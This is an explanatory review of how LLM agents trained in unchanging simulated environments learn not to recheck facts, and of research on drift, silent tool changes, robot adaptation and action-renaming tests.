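# Training AI agents to notice and re-plan around changes during long tasks

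## What can change during a task, and how agents are trained

Here, an AI agent means a large language model that works on a task by calling tools: it sends a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. These agents repair software, look up orders, book travel and run servers, and a single request can take hours. During that time, software teams may rename functions, move databases or withdraw permissions, and prices may change. A plan that was sound at the start may then rest on something false. Researchers study whether agents notice such changes and re-plan, and whether training can make them better at it. Training matters because most agents learn in simulated workplaces where nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

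### The agent loop

*Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview of how developers train agents, breaks an agent down into a language model, its instructions, its tools and the environment on which the tools act. The model generates text. When the text contains a tool call, the surrounding software pauses the model, runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The software then checks whether to stop, for instance because the model has declared the task finished or has reached its step limit. If not, the cycle repeats.

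Suppose a company asks an agent to move its booking website from an old server to a new one. The agent learns from the old configuration file that the site keeps its bookings in a database at the address db-1. It notes the address, draws up a plan and spends several hours copying files, installing software and running tests. Halfway through, another team moves the database to db-2, and nobody tells the agent.

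The *state* of the environment is everything true of it at a given moment, including the files on both servers, the programs running there, and the database's real address. The agent sees only part of the state, through *observations*, which are the text its tool calls return, such as the contents of a file or an error message. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the request to the agent's last action, and a *trajectory* is the ordered record of every observation and action in an episode. The agent chooses its next action based on the trajectory so far. After the move, the state contains db-2, but the trajectory still contains only db-1.

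Researchers usually describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent has to act on what it has seen so far, because the state itself is hidden. "Markov" means that the present state and the present action are enough to determine what can happen next, without the earlier history. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, a framework for training agents, write the rule for the next state as

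s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

where s is the state, a is the agent's action and T is a fixed function. If that rule holds and T contains no clockwork of its own, the database address can change only when the agent changes it. Nothing in the mathematics demands this. Wolfe allows for tools and environments that respond partly at random, and one can just as well add a third input, e(t), for whatever other people and systems do at step t. In the booking example e(t) is empty for hours and then, once, contains the move to db-2.

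### Kinds of drift

A *drift* is a change in the environment's state, tools or rules that the agent did not cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses the word differently, for an agent that wanders from its own objective over hundreds of steps. That is a separate failure, because an agent can keep to its goal and still write to a database that has moved.

Drifts differ in what changes. Some change a fact. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of disrupted errands, includes a task in which ticket prices move while the agent is buying the cheapest flight, so its choice is no longer the cheapest. Other drifts change a tool's name, its parameters (the fields that a call fills in) or its behaviour. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a tool that takes a new name but works as before from one that keeps its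 name but works differently, for example by multiplying a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The second change is worse because the old call still looks right. A tool can also become unavailable. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop whose address-book service goes down for maintenance, so the agent has to ask the customer for an address. Rules and permissions can change too. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removes write access to the folder where an agent's usual solution saves its results.

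A change can happen within an episode or between episodes. The move to db-2 happens within an episode, so the agent's own notes go stale while it works. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes an agent that returns to the same kind of task six times with its memory intact, while someone edits or deletes the underlying records between visits and leaves no changelog, version number or error to show it. An agent with no memory of earlier visits would be safe, or nearly safe, from changes between episodes, but habits that the model formed in training can be as out of date as notes from an earlier visit.

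Some changes produce an error and some do not. The old address db-1 might refuse connections, or the old database might keep running as an abandoned copy that accepts every booking the new site sends, though nobody will read them. The second case is a *silent change*, meaning that outdated calls still go through. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in a calendar service that renames its field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The service accepts a call with the old field name but stores an event with no participants. Silent changes can happen under ordinary conditions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets a server replace its tool definitions mid-session, and Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five production services ignored a parameter they did not recognise.

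Finally, a fault may be temporary or lasting. In the simulated tools of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout or a locked database works half the time, while a retry after "permission denied" or "not found" never works. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, match the response to the fault, retrying if it is temporary, taking another route if it is lasting, and stopping in an orderly way if no other route exists. But the agent often cannot tell at first which kind of fault it faces. A timeout from db-1 looks the same whether the database is restarting or permanently gone, and the agent has to retry once or twice, or look elsewhere, to find out.

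### Notice, diagnose, revise, verify

To finish the job after a drift, the agent has to notice that something has changed, work out what, revise its plan, and check that the revised plan produced the result the user wanted, and it can fail at any of these steps.

The agent may not notice the change. It writes db-1 into the new server's configuration, the site's front page loads, and the agent reports success. Hui and colleagues compared failed attempts with successful ones and found this to be a dominant pattern. Agents continued with the old plan and repeated the same calls with similar arguments, without first checking the current state. How often an agent notices a problem depends heavily on whether the tool returns an error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected single faults into the tool calls of six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents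 treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, where the environments sometimes produced errors of their own.

An agent can also notice a change but get the cause wrong. For example, when a site cannot reach its database, the agent might wrongly conclude that the password has expired and spend an hour on credentials. Hui and colleagues saw agents mistake a policy lockout for a badly formed parameter, and treat a task that had become impossible as one that needed another try.

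Singh and colleagues measured how often agents recognise a change, diagnose it and revise their strategy. They altered command-line tasks so that the usual solution no longer worked, and had a judge model label how far each attempt got. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 reached a diagnosis in 78.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%, and they revised their strategy in 77.5% and 47.1%. The choice of tasks favours GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues kept only altered tasks that it had solved at least once, and GPT-5.5 was also the judge. Even so, Grok-4.20 noticed changes about as often as GPT-5.5, so its 30-point deficit in revising its strategy came from what it did after noticing them.

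After an agent correctly diagnoses a change, it must still revise its plan by finding every step, finished or not, that relied on the old fact. For example, an agent might learn that the database is now at db-2 and correct the configuration file, but leave db-1 in the nightly backup script it wrote two hours earlier. Doing something different is not enough. Kraishan found that models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups recovered the task equally often. Kraishan's measure counts any different call as a change of plan, presumably including some that were no better than the previous call.

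Finally, the agent can fail at verification. It corrects every file, restarts the site, sees no error and stops, without making a test booking and checking that it appears in db-2. This kind of check is a *read-back*, a query of the stored state after an action to see what the action did. It is the most direct defence against silent changes because it does not depend on the service reporting its own failures. Hui and colleagues describe agents that rerouted or reassigned resources correctly but assumed the task had succeeded because the tool call had, and never checked whether the new arrangement met the full demand.

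### The two usual ways of training

Developers commonly train agents in two stages, starting with *trajectory fine-tuning*. As Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, developers record a strong "teacher" model's trajectories on a set of tasks, often filter them, and train a second model on the result. The second model learns to produce the teacher's next action, given everything the teacher had seen up to that point. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a survey of how researchers build training environments, the usual filter keeps only successful attempts, so tasks the teacher cannot solve contribute no training data. The survey describes this stage as a warm-up that should run until the model formats its tool calls properly and solves some tasks by itself, and says that too much of it can discourage the model from exploring.

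In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. For agents, the judge of success is usually a *checker*, a program that inspects the final state of the environment. In one example from *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, the agent must repair a web service that will not start, and a test script hidden from the agent checks whether the service responds. Hui and colleagues use several small checks per task, each returning 0 or 1, and the reward is the share passed. Such a checker does not rely on the agent's report of its own work, but it can miss failures that its tests don't cover. If the checker for the booking site only loads the front page, a site that still points at db-1 will pass.

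The most common algorithm for turning these rewards into training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO does without it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's score, its *advantage*, is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

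where r(i) is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. *Dr. MAS* (2026) applies the same formula to whole agent trajectories.

Say the agent makes eight attempts at moving the booking site, and the checker passes two of them. The rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that some variants leave out the division and use +0.75 and −0.25. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the other six, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities.

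The formula gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training discourages wise steps in failed attempts and reinforces useless steps in successful ones. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2 switched from GRPO back to an older method, PPO, for long tasks because their software cuts very long trajectories into pieces, and the number of pieces differs between attempts at the same task.

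### Single-trajectory training

Each attempt runs in its own clean, isolated copy of the environment, so eight attempts on a booking site need eight copies of the site. If they shared one, the first agent to delete a file would spoil the work of the other seven. Xi and colleagues start a separate copy for every attempt, and in their web-browsing tasks they restore each server to its initial state after every episode. This isolation is sound engineering, but it also means that only the agent ever acts on its copy.

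*Single-trajectory training* is training in which each task has one fixed course of outside events. In practice there are no outside events, so only the agent's own actions change the world. The term refers to the world's trajectory, not to the number of trajectories the agent produces. The eight attempts above may differ because the model samples its actions, but even eight thousand attempts would be single-trajectory training if the database stayed at db-1 throughout all of them. Fine-tuning on a teacher's recorded trajectories also counts if only the teacher's actions changed the world. Some environments fall partly outside the definition, such as customer-service simulations in which a simulated user can also act, for example by restarting a phone.

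Lv and colleagues call the premise that the environment won't change on its own during a task the "static world assumption", and find it behind both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for tool use. Developers can drop the assumption by building changes into the tasks, provided the checker can still grade the outcome. If they keep it, an address the agent reads at the start of a task is still correct at the end, so the agent gains nothing by reading it again.

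## Why training in an unchanging world teaches agents not to check

Rereading an address takes a little time, and it helps only if the address might have changed since the first reading. How often an agent should check again therefore depends on how often things change, so an agent trained where nothing changes learns not to check.

### The value of a check

Suppose that at each step a fact the agent relies on changes with a small probability h. The fact survives one step with probability 1 − h and survives n steps with probability (1 − h)^n. So n steps after the agent last checked, the chance that the fact has changed is

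q = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Let a check cost c, and let L be the loss that the agent averts if the check reveals a change. On average, the check pays when

qL > c

If h = 0.01, or about one change per hundred steps, then five steps after the agent reads db-1 in the configuration file, q is about 0.05, and L must exceed about 20c to justify checking again. Fifty steps after the reading, q is about 0.39 and L need only exceed about 2.5c. In the booking example, c is one command that prints a file, while L may be a day's bookings written to an abandoned database, so checking again after fifty steps is well worth it. An agent that knew these quantities would recheck old facts but not fresh ones, and would take particular care before any step it could not undo.

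The inequality assumes that a check always reveals the change and that a missed change does its full damage. Error messages make L smaller. If db-1 refuses connections, the agent will find out at its next query anyway, so an early check saves only the work it would have done before that query, and checking is most useful when a change produces no error.

Often the damage builds up gradually, because each step taken on a stale fact wastes some amount w. An agent that checks every n steps then pays c/n per step for its checks. A change falls on average about halfway between two checks, so the agent also loses roughly hwn/2 per step to stale work. The total is smallest at

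n = √(2c / (hw))

If h is 0.01 and a check takes as much time as one wasted step, the best interval between checks is about 14 steps. If h is 0.0001, it is about 141 steps. As h approaches zero, the interval grows without limit, and at zero the best policy is never to check again.

Single-trajectory training sets h to exactly zero, so q is zero for every n, and the size of L in the real world makes no difference. Whether the agent keeps checking then depends on c. Suppose an episode ends after 60 steps and moving the booking site takes 57. An agent that rereads the configuration file four times runs out of steps and fails. GRPO gives that attempt a below-average score and lowers the probability of every action in it, including the rereadings. A penalty on long attempts has the same effect.

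If the step limit is generous and the checker looks only at the final state, attempts with and without rereading earn the same reward on average, so training doesn't systematically favour either. An agent may keep the habit of rereading from an earlier stage of training or lose it by chance, but the reward will not create the habit.

This argument applies only to rechecking things the agent has already read and has not touched, which an unchanging world doesn't reward. Such a world still rewards an agent for reading a fact the first time. It also rewards the agent for checking its own work, because its commands can fail or have side effects. An agent trained this way may well learn to make a test booking before it reports success.

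### What recorded runs leave out

Trajectory fine-tuning involves no reward, so the trade-off between the effort and benefit of checking does not directly apply. It has a related gap, though, because the student model can copy only what the teacher did. If nothing changed during the recordings, none of them shows a teacher finding the database gone, tracing it to db-2 and going back to correct the backup script. They do contain many cases of a teacher reading an address at step 10 and using it at step 200 without checking it again. A cautious teacher might reread the address and pass that habit on, but each rereading would return the same address, so the student would still have no example of what to do when the address has changed.

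Robotics has a partial remedy for a related problem, in which the student's own mistakes lead it into situations the teacher never visited. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that OpenAI used to copy a trained policy (the learned rule that picks each action) into a new network without starting over. The student acts in the simulator, and at each moment training pulls its choice towards what the teacher would have done in the same situation. The student therefore gets guidance on situations caused by its own mistakes, but none on a moved database unless something in the simulator moves the database. For both imitation and reinforcement learning, then, the training environment has to supply the changes.

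### Variation between episodes and change within one

A developer might try to supply that ingredient by placing the database at db-1 in half of the training episodes and at db-2 in the other half. An agent that always uses db-1 would then fail half the time, so training rewards it for reading the configuration file. But h is still zero within each episode, so once the agent has read the address, a second reading is as useless as it was when all the sites were identical. The best policy is to find out early where the database is and then rely on that address. A second reading becomes useful only if the database can move after the first.

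*NS-Gym*, a toolkit for simulating environments that change, writes the probability of the next state as P(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ stands for conditions such as how slippery a frozen lake is. A scheduler controls when θ changes, and a separate function controls how. The paper also reviews earlier work, including studies in which θ changes only between episodes and others in which it can change at every step.

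The toolkit also separates problems by what the agent is told about the change. The agent may receive a flag that something has changed, a flag with the size of the change, or no notice. An agent that can count on a flag has no reason to check for itself, and training with flags would teach it to wait for one. So training rewards a late check only if the change comes mid-episode and unannounced.

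### Domain randomisation and the robot hand

Roboticists found the limits of training in an unchanging world early, because a simulator never quite matches the robot it models. Their standard response was *domain randomisation*, which *Adaptation of Quadruped Robot Locomotion with Meta-Learning* (2021) describes as training on a distribution of environment parameters that should cover the conditions the robot will meet. Developers have since applied the idea to the tool descriptions that language models read.

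Akkaya and colleagues trained a vision model on simulated pictures to judge how a Rubik's Cube was turned. Without randomisation of lighting, colours and camera positions, the model's error was about 4 degrees on simulated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones. Randomisation raised the error on simulated pictures to about 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real ones to about 8.

For the robot hand itself, an automatic procedure replaced manually chosen parameter ranges. Training starts in a single simulated environment set to values measured on the real hand. The procedure then picks a parameter, such as friction, and tests the policy at the edge of that parameter's current range. The range widens slightly if the policy averages at least 20 successful moves per episode and narrows if it averages 10 or fewer. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and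 the heaviest simulated cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

A test of the effect used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, with a maximum of 50 successes. Two policies trained for the same time and with the same settings did about equally well in simulation, averaging 42.5 successes with hand-picked ranges and 40.5 with automatic ranges. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the policy with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 successes and the policy with automatic ranges 13.3. Broad variation between episodes clearly helped a great deal on the real hand.

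Nearly all of that variation was between episodes. The simulator drew gravity, friction, cube size and other properties at the start of each episode and kept them fixed until the end. It also added an "adversary", a network with random weights that disturbed the hand's movements and pushed the cube, and those weights stayed fixed for the episode too. Only some of the noise in the sensor readings, actions and action delays was new at each step. By the argument above, training this way should produce a policy that works out which world it is in and then commits to that answer.

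The evidence supports the first half of that prediction well. Akkaya and colleagues trained small networks to predict environment parameters from the policy's running memory. At the start of an episode, the networks' predictions were no better than chance. Within 120 steps, or just under ten seconds, they correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. They did much worse on the Rubik's Cube's mass, at 50 to 60%, presumably because mass mattered less to how the hand had to move.

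To test whether the policy had then committed, they ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, and disturbed it after the 10th and 30th flips. In undisturbed trials, the hand settled at about 4 seconds per flip, about 1.6 seconds faster than its first flip. When the simulator redrew all the physical parameters mid-trial, which had never happened in training, the hand slowed sharply and then sped up again over the following flips.

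However, the hand was more likely to fail after the physics changed than after the experimenters wiped its memory and left the physics alone. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy kept making movements suited to the old physics. If so, outdated information about the physics did more harm than having none. The comparison is imperfect because physics that the hand has already handled for ten flips is probably easier than newly sampled physics.

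In trials where a joint broke after the 10th flip, failures jumped and then declined, but the hand never quite caught up with hands whose joint had been broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy may have "locked in" what it learned about a healthy hand, or that it may simply have had ten more flips to learn about the injury when the joint was broken from the start. They do not choose between these explanations.

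Still, the result weakens any argument that training without mid-episode change must produce an agent that can't handle it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that such training teaches agents not to check. The hand automatically receives the positions of its fingertips and the cube 12.5 times a second, so there is no separate act of checking for training to discourage. A change in friction also shows up in its next movement. A language-model agent learns the database's address only by looking it up, and if the address changes silently, nothing prompts the agent to look again.

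The two kinds of memory may also differ in how long they last. Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after a long struggle with one face, and guessed that the policy had "forgotten" how the cube behaves in a flip. A memory that fades has to be refreshed, whereas an agent's trajectory preserves the line with db-1 word for word for as long as it stays in the model's input.

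### Robots that refit their model at every step

A year before the Rubik's Cube results, *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) built updating from recent experience into its method. Its robots choose movements by simulating them in a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Meta-learning here means training the network so that a small amount of recent data is enough to correct it.

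At each step the robot takes its last M steps and makes one correction to the network's parameters θ:

θ′ = θ + ψ · ∇ (1/M) Σ log p(s(m+1) | s(m), a(m))

The sum runs over those M steps, p is the probability the model gave to what happened next, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and ψ sets the size of the correction. The robot nudges the model towards parameters that would have predicted those steps better. Training chooses θ and ψ so that the corrected model predicts the *next* K steps well. After each movement the robot resets the model to θ and computes a new correction from the latest M steps.

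In the main experiments M was 16 or 32 steps, less than a second. Nothing older than that can influence the correction, so the robot cannot commit to an early impression of its world even if doing so would help. It also doesn't need to notice changes, because it rechecks everything at every step, using observations it receives without taking extra actions.

In most of the training, conditions changed only between runs. For each run, the simulator disabled one joint of a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" or one leg of a simulated four-legged "ant". In the tests, the failure came mid-run. The exception was a task in which the half-cheetah ran across floating blocks that differed in friction and damping, so the ground also changed within each training run.

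The method beat the other approaches in all of these tests when each had the same small amount of training data. In the tests with the ant whose leg failed mid-run and the floating blocks, it even beat a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment. Nagabandi and colleagues also let an ordinarily trained dynamics model update itself at test time in the same way, with a gradient step on recent data. In the tests that needed fast adaptation, this model did worse than the same model without updates. The ability to update was not enough, because ordinary training had not prepared the model to use it.

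They also tested the method on a real six-legged robot small enough to hold in one hand. The robot trained on about 30 minutes of data from each of three surfaces, carpet, styrofoam and turf. It coped with a missing leg, a slope, a load to pull and errors in its position estimates, none of which had occurred in training. On the three training surfaces, it followed its course only about as well as a robot with a fixed model, as we would expect from the value-of-checking formula. Testing only in familiar conditions would have given no reason to prefer the adaptive robot.

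Another experiment comes closest to varying h in training. Nagabandi and colleagues trained several models of a robot arm on equal amounts of data, each with a different range of disturbing forces. The model trained without disturbances did worst in testing, and the one trained on the widest range did best. Three models trained on ranges in between performed about equally well under a force outside their training range. So training should probably include some changes, but it need not include the exact change the robot will later face.

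Later work extended the approach to more kinds of change. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (2021) applied it to a simulated four-legged robot that faced motor failures, sudden pushes and friction that varied over time. *Adaptation of Quadruped Robot Locomotion with Meta-Learning* tried meta-learning on a real four-legged robot, as an alternative to domain randomisation. The meta-trained robot could perform a wide range of walking tasks about as well as a robot trained on a single task.

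These robots are a limiting case for the argument about checking, because c was near zero and they received observations without having to request them. Under those conditions, variation between episodes was often enough to teach them to recover within an episode. The argument applies fully only where looking is a separate action that the agent has to choose.

### Simple worlds with changing rules

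Grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares and handles a few objects, are closer to tool use in one respect: the agent may not be able to tell that a rule has changed until it acts on the old one. *NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, presents a set of grid worlds in which the agent gathers wood and other materials to craft a bow or a pogo stick. It introduces twelve kinds of sudden change. In one, the commands swap effects, so that "turn left" moves the agent forward, much like a tool that keeps its name but does something else. In another, a fence goes up around the crafting table.

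Some of their changes help the agent. For example, an axe appears that doubles what the agent gets from breaking things. L in the formula should therefore also include gains that the agent would miss without checking.

In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) measured how long agents take to recover from such changes. In one task, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The yellow key opens the door for five million steps, and then, from the start of a new episode, only the blue key works. Balloch tested a standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, alone and with ten different add-ons that encourage exploration. Among runs that mastered both versions of the task, the average time to regain 95% of the best performance ranged from just under 1 million steps to about 1.6 million.

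Balloch's agents took a million steps to switch keys, while the robot hand found its grip again within a few flips, but the two adapted in different ways. Balloch's agents adapted by further training, which changed the network's weights. The hand's weights stayed fixed and only its memory changed. An agent halfway through a server migration is normally in the hand's position, because it can only work with what is in its input. Balloch's figures therefore measure how long relearning takes after training in one fixed world, not how well an agent can notice a change during an episode. They also show that the first five million steps had done little to prepare the agents for a different key.

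Balloch's other finding is more directly relevant to checking. In a second task, a pool of deadly lava blocks the short way to the goal, then becomes harmless, so the agent can walk straight across. Only some of the exploration methods found this shortcut. Balloch suggests the others probably missed it because performance never dropped. The old route still worked, so the agents had no incentive to look for a better one. Several methods "recovered" by the 95% measure in only about 20,000 steps, with no variation between runs, presumably because they had lost nothing. Dreamer, a well-known method that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, also failed to find the shortcut.

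The ticket-buying agent whose flight is no longer the cheapest has a similar problem. Its purchase goes through, and it would find the better option only if it checked current prices without being prompted.

Balloch's changes happen between episodes. Aryan, Liu and Childress (2025) argue that existing benchmarks mostly leave each episode static, so they designed *AbideGym* to make changes during an episode. They started from the same kind of key-and-door puzzle. If the agent stands still for too long, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears that opens the door instead. If it stays idle even longer, the grid grows from four squares a side to six and then eight, with new walls, and the agent goes back to the start. They report no training results, so we don't yet know what agents would learn there.

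Agents trained in this environment may not learn to check, because the rules change only when the agent dawdles. An agent that walks briskly to the key and the door never meets a change, so h falls to zero just as the agent becomes competent. The simplest thing for it to learn is to keep moving. The environment's state also includes a field that records whether a disturbance is active. If a developer passes that field on to the agent, the agent can wait for the flag instead of checking. Changes that happen regardless of what the agent does, and that it can discover only by looking, would test the argument better.

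### Whether pretraining already supplies the habit

Balloch's agents started from random weights and learned only from their grid. A large language model starts agent training after pretraining on a large part of the internet, including bug reports about renamed functions, forum threads in which last year's fix no longer works, and logs of engineers discovering that a server has moved. In the terms used above, h was never zero in pretraining. Pretraining may already have taught the model that facts go out of date, and a comparatively short period of training in static environments may do it no harm.

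The robot hand lends this objection some support. Akkaya and colleagues expected the hand to learn to adapt because its training worlds were too varied for the network to memorise a separate solution for each. This could apply even more strongly to web text. Recent language models do have some ability to adapt, as GPT-5.5 showed in Singh and colleagues' altered command-line tasks. But we cannot tell from a good score on those tasks where the ability came from, and the failure of the usual solution already hinted that something had changed.

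A model may also know that facts go stale but not act on that knowledge unprompted. For example, it may be able to explain why one should reread a configuration file before a risky step, yet not do so after thousands of training episodes in which rereading never helped. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what people write, and people often write about changes they discover but rarely about rereading a file and finding it unchanged.

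An experiment could settle the matter by following one model through training. In each task, a fact would change silently, at a known rate, after the agent had read it, and the experimenter would record how often the agent rereads it 5 steps later and 50 steps later. An agent that accounts for how old its information is should reread more often at 50 steps than at 5, and more often still before a step it cannot undo. The experimenter would measure this once the model had learned to format its tool calls, again after reinforcement learning in static environments, and, in a parallel copy, after the same amount of reinforcement learning with changes injected.

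If the habit of not checking comes from pretraining, it should appear at the first measurement and persist through the static training, and the copy trained with changes should do little better. If static training instead wears away a habit of checking, rereading should decline during that training even as success on static tasks rises, and it should decline fastest where each step is penalized. Repeating the tests with a line in the instructions warning that facts may change during the task would also help. If that line restores the checking, the model can still check but no longer does so by default, and a better prompt might make retraining unnecessary. The changes have to be silent in every test, because an error message would alert even an agent that doesn't check.

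## Agents trained on recorded runs, tested with renamed actions

An agent trained in an environment that never changes may struggle in a different one, even when the prompt explains the differences. Several research groups have tested this by training models on recorded runs and then altering the interface (the names, formats and rules through which the agent acts). When they test the same model before and after training, the results also help determine whether agent training reduces the flexibility a model gained in pretraining.

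### Renaming the actions and nothing else

Gu and colleagues call their test PIPE, short for Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation. In the environments they use, the prompt lists each available action with its name, a description of what it does and the format for calling it. PIPE uses a thin layer of software to change the names in everything the agent reads and to translate the agent's calls back before they reach the environment. The environment, tasks and scoring stay the same.

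*Synonym* renaming replaces each action name with a word of similar meaning. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press". Several reviewers checked whether any of the synonyms might make a task easier or harder. *Symbol* renaming replaces the names with z1, z2 and so on, so the agent has to learn from the descriptions what each action does. Under both kinds of renaming, an agent that uses an old name gets an error.

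The prompt gives the new names from the start and they don't change during the task, so the agent needs to read the list of actions only once. PIPE therefore tests how much an agent depends on the action names in its training data. It cannot show whether the agent would notice a name that changed halfway through a task, and it does not measure the effect of any habit the agent might form by using a tool successfully before the change.

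Gu and colleagues measure the dependence as a gap,

Δ = (s1 + s2)/2 − s0

where s0 is the score with the original names, s1 the score with synonyms and s2 the score with symbols. A negative Δ is a loss.

They ran the test in 16 environments, six from the AgentBench collection and ten from AgentGym. The tasks include household chores described in text, shopping, database queries and word games. On AgentBench, they compared four models that other developers had fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories (three sizes of AgentLM, and Agent-FLAN) with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. For AgentGym, they fine-tuned two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models themselves and tested each model before and after fine-tuning.

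### How far the scores fell

Scores fell most on AgentBench's version of WebShop. AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original action names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. The smaller AgentLM model fell from 55.2 and the larger one from 50.2, both to below 3. GPT-3.5 rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and to 50.5 with symbols.

That contrast alone is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the AgentLM models are built on Llama 2, an open model from 2023 that might cope badly with unfamiliar names with or without fine-tuning. The AgentGym results avoid this problem by comparing each model with itself. Each cell in the table gives the scores with original names, synonyms and symbols, in that order.

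| Environment | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | Gemma3-12B | 22.5 / 25 / 27 | 46 / 31.5 / 13 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 46 / 47 / 52 | 51 / 36.5 / 37.5 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Gemma3-12B | 38.7 / 35.8 / 29.7 | 84.7 / 57.1 / 50.6 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3-8B | 60.1 / 55.3 / 50.8 | 86.2 / 67.1 / 59.5 |
| WebShop | Gemma3-12B | 16.0 / 15.6 / 10.9 | 86.5 / 78.0 / 76.8 |
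| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 10.8 / 13.3 / 14.6 | 86.4 / 80.4 / 84.7 |

Before fine-tuning, renaming the actions changed the average scores of Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B by at most about seven points, and sometimes raised them. After fine-tuning, renaming lowered Gemma3-12B's score by about 24 points in ALFWorld and 31 in SciWorld, and Qwen3-8B's by 14 and 23. So the models could work with unfamiliar names before fine-tuning, and training on recorded runs made them worse at it.

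In SciWorld and WebShop, all four fine-tuned models still beat their earlier versions after the actions were renamed, usually by a wide margin in WebShop. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models learned something real about the tasks but also came to depend on the names. In ALFWorld, that dependence outweighed the learning, and all four fine-tuned models scored below their earlier versions when symbols replaced the names, though one did so by only half a point.

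AgentLM's loss of about 50 points in WebShop is also an extreme case. The four newer models lost between 4 and 23 points in AgentGym's version of the shop. They differ from AgentLM in both the underlying model and the recordings used for training, and the study does not separate the effects of these two differences.

In some environments, renaming the actions had little effect on any of the models. Fine-tuned models' scores changed little in SQLGym, where the agent writes database queries. In TextCraft, a crafting game, they handled the new names about as well as untrained models did. Four other AgentGym environments have only 20 or 25 test tasks each, so one task is worth four or five points and small gaps in scores there mean very little.

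Gu and colleagues class GPT-5-mini as untrained, but it also scored lower when actions were renamed. In AgentBench's WebShop, it scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.25 with symbols. In AgentGym's version, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 under either renaming. "Untrained" here means only that Gu and colleagues know of no fine-tuning on these recordings, and OpenAI may have trained the model on similar tasks. In any case, a model can depend on familiar names without the kind of training that PIPE was designed to examine.

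Agent-FLAN appeared less affected by renaming than AgentLM in several environments. It gained about two points from renaming in Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, and in a set of operating-system tasks. Its developers had tried to separate learning formats from learning to reason, which might explain this, but Gu and colleagues did not test that explanation. Agent-FLAN's original scores in those two environments were also only 8.5 and 6.25, so they had little room to fall. In WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to zero with symbols.

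In an earlier paper, *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) retrained Agent-FLAN on the newer Llama 3, and it solved 67.2% of ALFWorld tasks. But the agent could not cope even when they reordered the action descriptions in the prompt.

### Calling an action that no longer exists

In one WebShop episode, the agent had to find a men's dress shirt that met several conditions. The prompt listed two valid actions, "find" and "press". The agent sensibly decided to select the matching filters, but used "click" to select one. It got an error stating that "click" was invalid and that it should use "press". It then used "click" again, on the size "xx-large", and got the same error. In ALFWorld, another agent kept using "go to" after the action had been renamed "navigate to", even though each error message included the correct name.

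Imitation explains this failure better than the argument about checking does. An agent that never rereads a configuration file lacks the information it needs, but this agent had the correct action name in its prompt and again in the error, and only had to use it. In the recordings, a thought about selecting a filter is followed by `click`, and keeping only successful runs leaves few examples, if any, of a teacher being told that `click` does not exist.

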